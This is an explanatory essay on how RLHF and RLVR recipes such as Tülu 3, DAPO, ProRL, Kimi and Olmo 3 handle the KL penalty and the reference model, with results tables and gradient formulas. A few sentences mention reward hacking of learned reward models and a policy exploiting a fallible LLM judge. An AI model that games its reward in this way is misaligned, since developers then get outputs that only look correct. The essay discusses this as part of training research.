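Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution. Tülu 3 used RLVR as the last stage, after DPO, and kept a KL penalty. This stage started from the DPO model, so the penalty measured distance from that model and no longer from the SFT model. A recipe with a fixed reference in each stage can therefore still change the reference between stages.

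Many later recipes build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The original version also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model. In March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a modified version that removes that penalty.

*DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning to reason at length doesn't need to be kept close to the original. RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, but learning to reason at length can change a model a great deal. This argument is weak on its own, because a policy can move far without all of the movement being useful. A better reason is that DAPO's reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. *DAPO* uses this rule to avoid the reward hacking that learned reward models are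 prone to.

DAPO raised Qwen 2.5 32B from near zero to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Plain GRPO reached 30%. The published breakdown attributes the 20-point difference to five other changes:

| Change, added in order | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
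| Penalize excessive length gradually | 41 |
| Weight every token equally | 42 |
| Skip prompts that are always right or always wrong | 50 |

DAPO removes the KL penalty, but its results table has no separate row for that change. The paper therefore shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

DAPO still limits each update. Like PPO, it compares the policy with the version that generated the current responses, and it stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.28 times its value under that version. As in other trust-region methods, the limit moves with the policy, so a token that started at a probability of 0.01 and gained the full factor each round could approach certainty after about 19 rounds.

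Other developers soon dropped the KL term too. *UloRL* (July 2025) adopts the removal as one of several features taken from DAPO. *Olmo 3* calls it common practice and cites DAPO and the report on GLM-4.5, another open model. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses DAPO's settings with the KL coefficients at zero, which removes the restraint on the policy, but its trainer still does much of the computation a reference model requires because it runs that model to compute log-probabilities.

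### ProRL's resets and the Kimi objective

ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy from time to time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its developers argued that ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for distance from the fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective.

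One would expect a stall like this near the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. Resetting the reference model moves that optimum further away, as a smaller β would.

ProRL also clears the optimizer's state at each reset, including running averages of past gradients that affect the size and direction of later steps. Better progress after a reset could therefore come from the new reference, the cleared state or both. Zhang and Zhang's comparison of fixed and regularly reset references is stronger evidence for changing the reference.

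The penalty in GRPO and ProRL also pulls differently from the one in classic RLHF. For each sampled token, the survey gives its contribution to the gradient of the token's log-probability as

β × ( π_ref / π − 1 )

If the policy makes a token ten times as likely as the reference does, the contribution is −0.9β, and even at a million times as likely it is only about −β. If the policy makes a token ten times less likely, the contribution is +9β. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this is the gradient that reduces the KL divergence from the reference to the policy, the reverse of the usual direction. It does more to preserve what the reference would have written than to restrain a new exploit. Findings about KL penalties in RLHF may therefore not carry over to these recipes.

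Long training with resets can still run into other limits. *BroRL* (2025) started from a ProRLv2 model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. The model stagnated and then declined when training continued with 16 responses per prompt, but it improved steadily with 512.

The Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, both from 2025, go further and use the current policy as the reference. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues describe the method as fitting log policy ratios to rewards with a squared loss. In the notation used for DPO, the loss for a sampled response is

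( r(y) − b − β log[ π(y) / π_now(y) ] )²

Here π_now is the policy at the start of the update and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of the sampled responses. The formula follows from the same equation as DPO, so the loss is zero at the optimum of the KL-penalized objective if π_now is the reference and b equals β log Z.

The average reward is a good substitute for β log Z when the penalty is strong. In the three-response example, the reference's average reward is 0.70, while β log Z is 1.03 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = 10. A strong penalty is workable here because the reference moves after every update.

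On the first step of each update, the policy and the reference are identical, so the log ratio is zero. The gradient then depends only on whether a response scored above or below the baseline, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. On later steps with the same responses, the reference limits how far the policy moves before training moves on to new ones. It does not keep the policy near the original model. Huang and colleagues also count DeepSeek's methods among those that reset the reference.

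| Recipe | Date | Training data | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Preference pairs | Fixed, β = 5 with length normalization |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Checkable answers | Fixed, KL penalty with β = 0.05 (8B model) |
| DAPO | March 2025 | Checkable answers | No KL penalty |
| ProRL | 2025 | Checkable answers | KL penalty with periodic resets |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Current policy |
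| UloRL | July 2025 | Checkable answers | No KL penalty |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Preference pairs | Fixed, in DPO |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Checkable answers and judged chat | No KL penalty |

### Why a checkable reward changes the argument

The main argument for staying close to the reference model is that a learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves away. This still holds for preference rewards, but the argument is much weaker for a checkable reward, such as a program that compares a final number with the right one, because the program is equally accurate however unusual the text before the number is. When Ai2 added a reward model's scores to the checkable reward in Tülu 3, the results were noisier, and scores on grade-school mathematics were worse than with the checkable reward alone.

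Checkers also have faults. In DAPO, the standard penalty for responses that hit the length limit punished sound reasoning just for being long, and ignoring those responses added 6 points. But developers can find and fix a rule like this more easily than an unknown error in a neural network.

A checkable reward also doesn't replace the reference model's other function, which is to preserve whatever the reward does not measure. A correct answer to a math problem receives full reward even if the model has become unsafe, unreadable or worse at conversation. In Ai2's Tülu 3 experiments, training on grade-school mathematics with a smaller β moved the policy further from the DPO model and usually lowered the average over all benchmarks. In one set of runs, though, the model that had moved furthest had the highest average. The final 8B model gained 3.3 points on grade-school mathematics and lost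 1.7 on safety.

Olmo 3 reports that removing the KL penalty did not cause overoptimization or instability. But training only on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs, made the model better at following those instructions and worse at general chat. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, instructions and chat avoided this trade-off without the penalty. The mixture gave lower training rewards in each area than specialized runs did, but similar or better benchmark results.

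About a fifth of the prompts in that mixture were general chat, and another language model scored the responses to them. Olmo 3 therefore used more than checkable rewards, which suggests that a KL penalty may be unnecessary even when some rewards come from a fallible judge. This evidence is limited because the other four fifths of the data may have kept the policy from exploiting the judge.

A KL penalty also doesn't have to prevent a model from learning to give correct answers. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time. A policy that gives only the reference's correct solutions, in the same relative proportions, has a KL divergence from the reference of log 5, or about 1.6 nats. Tülu 3 used a reward of 10 for a correct answer, so at β = 0.05 this policy would gain 8 in average reward and incur a penalty of 0.08. The penalty becomes a serious obstacle when a model has to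 write in a new way. If the trainer sums the penalty over the response, a drift of 0.01 nats per token over a 10,000-token solution adds up to 100 nats, which is a penalty of 5 at the same β. GRPO averages the penalty over tokens, so length alone does not increase it.

### What the recipes cannot show

Counting recipes overstates the evidence because many of them were not chosen independently. Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 come from one institute, and OLMo 2 took its recipe from Tülu 3. UloRL took its KL setting from DAPO. If the original choice was poor but did little damage, later developers would have had no reason to notice.

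Computing resources also influence the choice, particularly in online training, where the reference has to stay available to score new responses. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, note that developers often store the reference at reduced precision to save memory. Speed may matter less. In a typical Olmo 3 run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, and the trainer worked for only 125 of them because it had to wait for responses to be generated. An extra pass through a reference would probably have fitted into that wait.

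Recipes also change many things at once, so a recipe's success is little evidence about any one change. Olmo 3 lists removing the KL term as one of seven modifications to GRPO, alongside new rules for sampling, clipping and weighting. Developers rarely have the budget to test each change separately at full scale, and Ai2 says its reinforcement learning experiments were too long and expensive to cover every option.

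DAPO's developers first tried to reproduce DeepSeek's 47% on AIME with plain GRPO. They got 30% and suspected that DeepSeek's report had omitted critical details. They made the same complaint about OpenAI's account of o1. The leading closed laboratories disclose little about their training, so whether they use a reference model is largely unknown. Among open models, Huang and colleagues see little consensus even on which objective to optimize.
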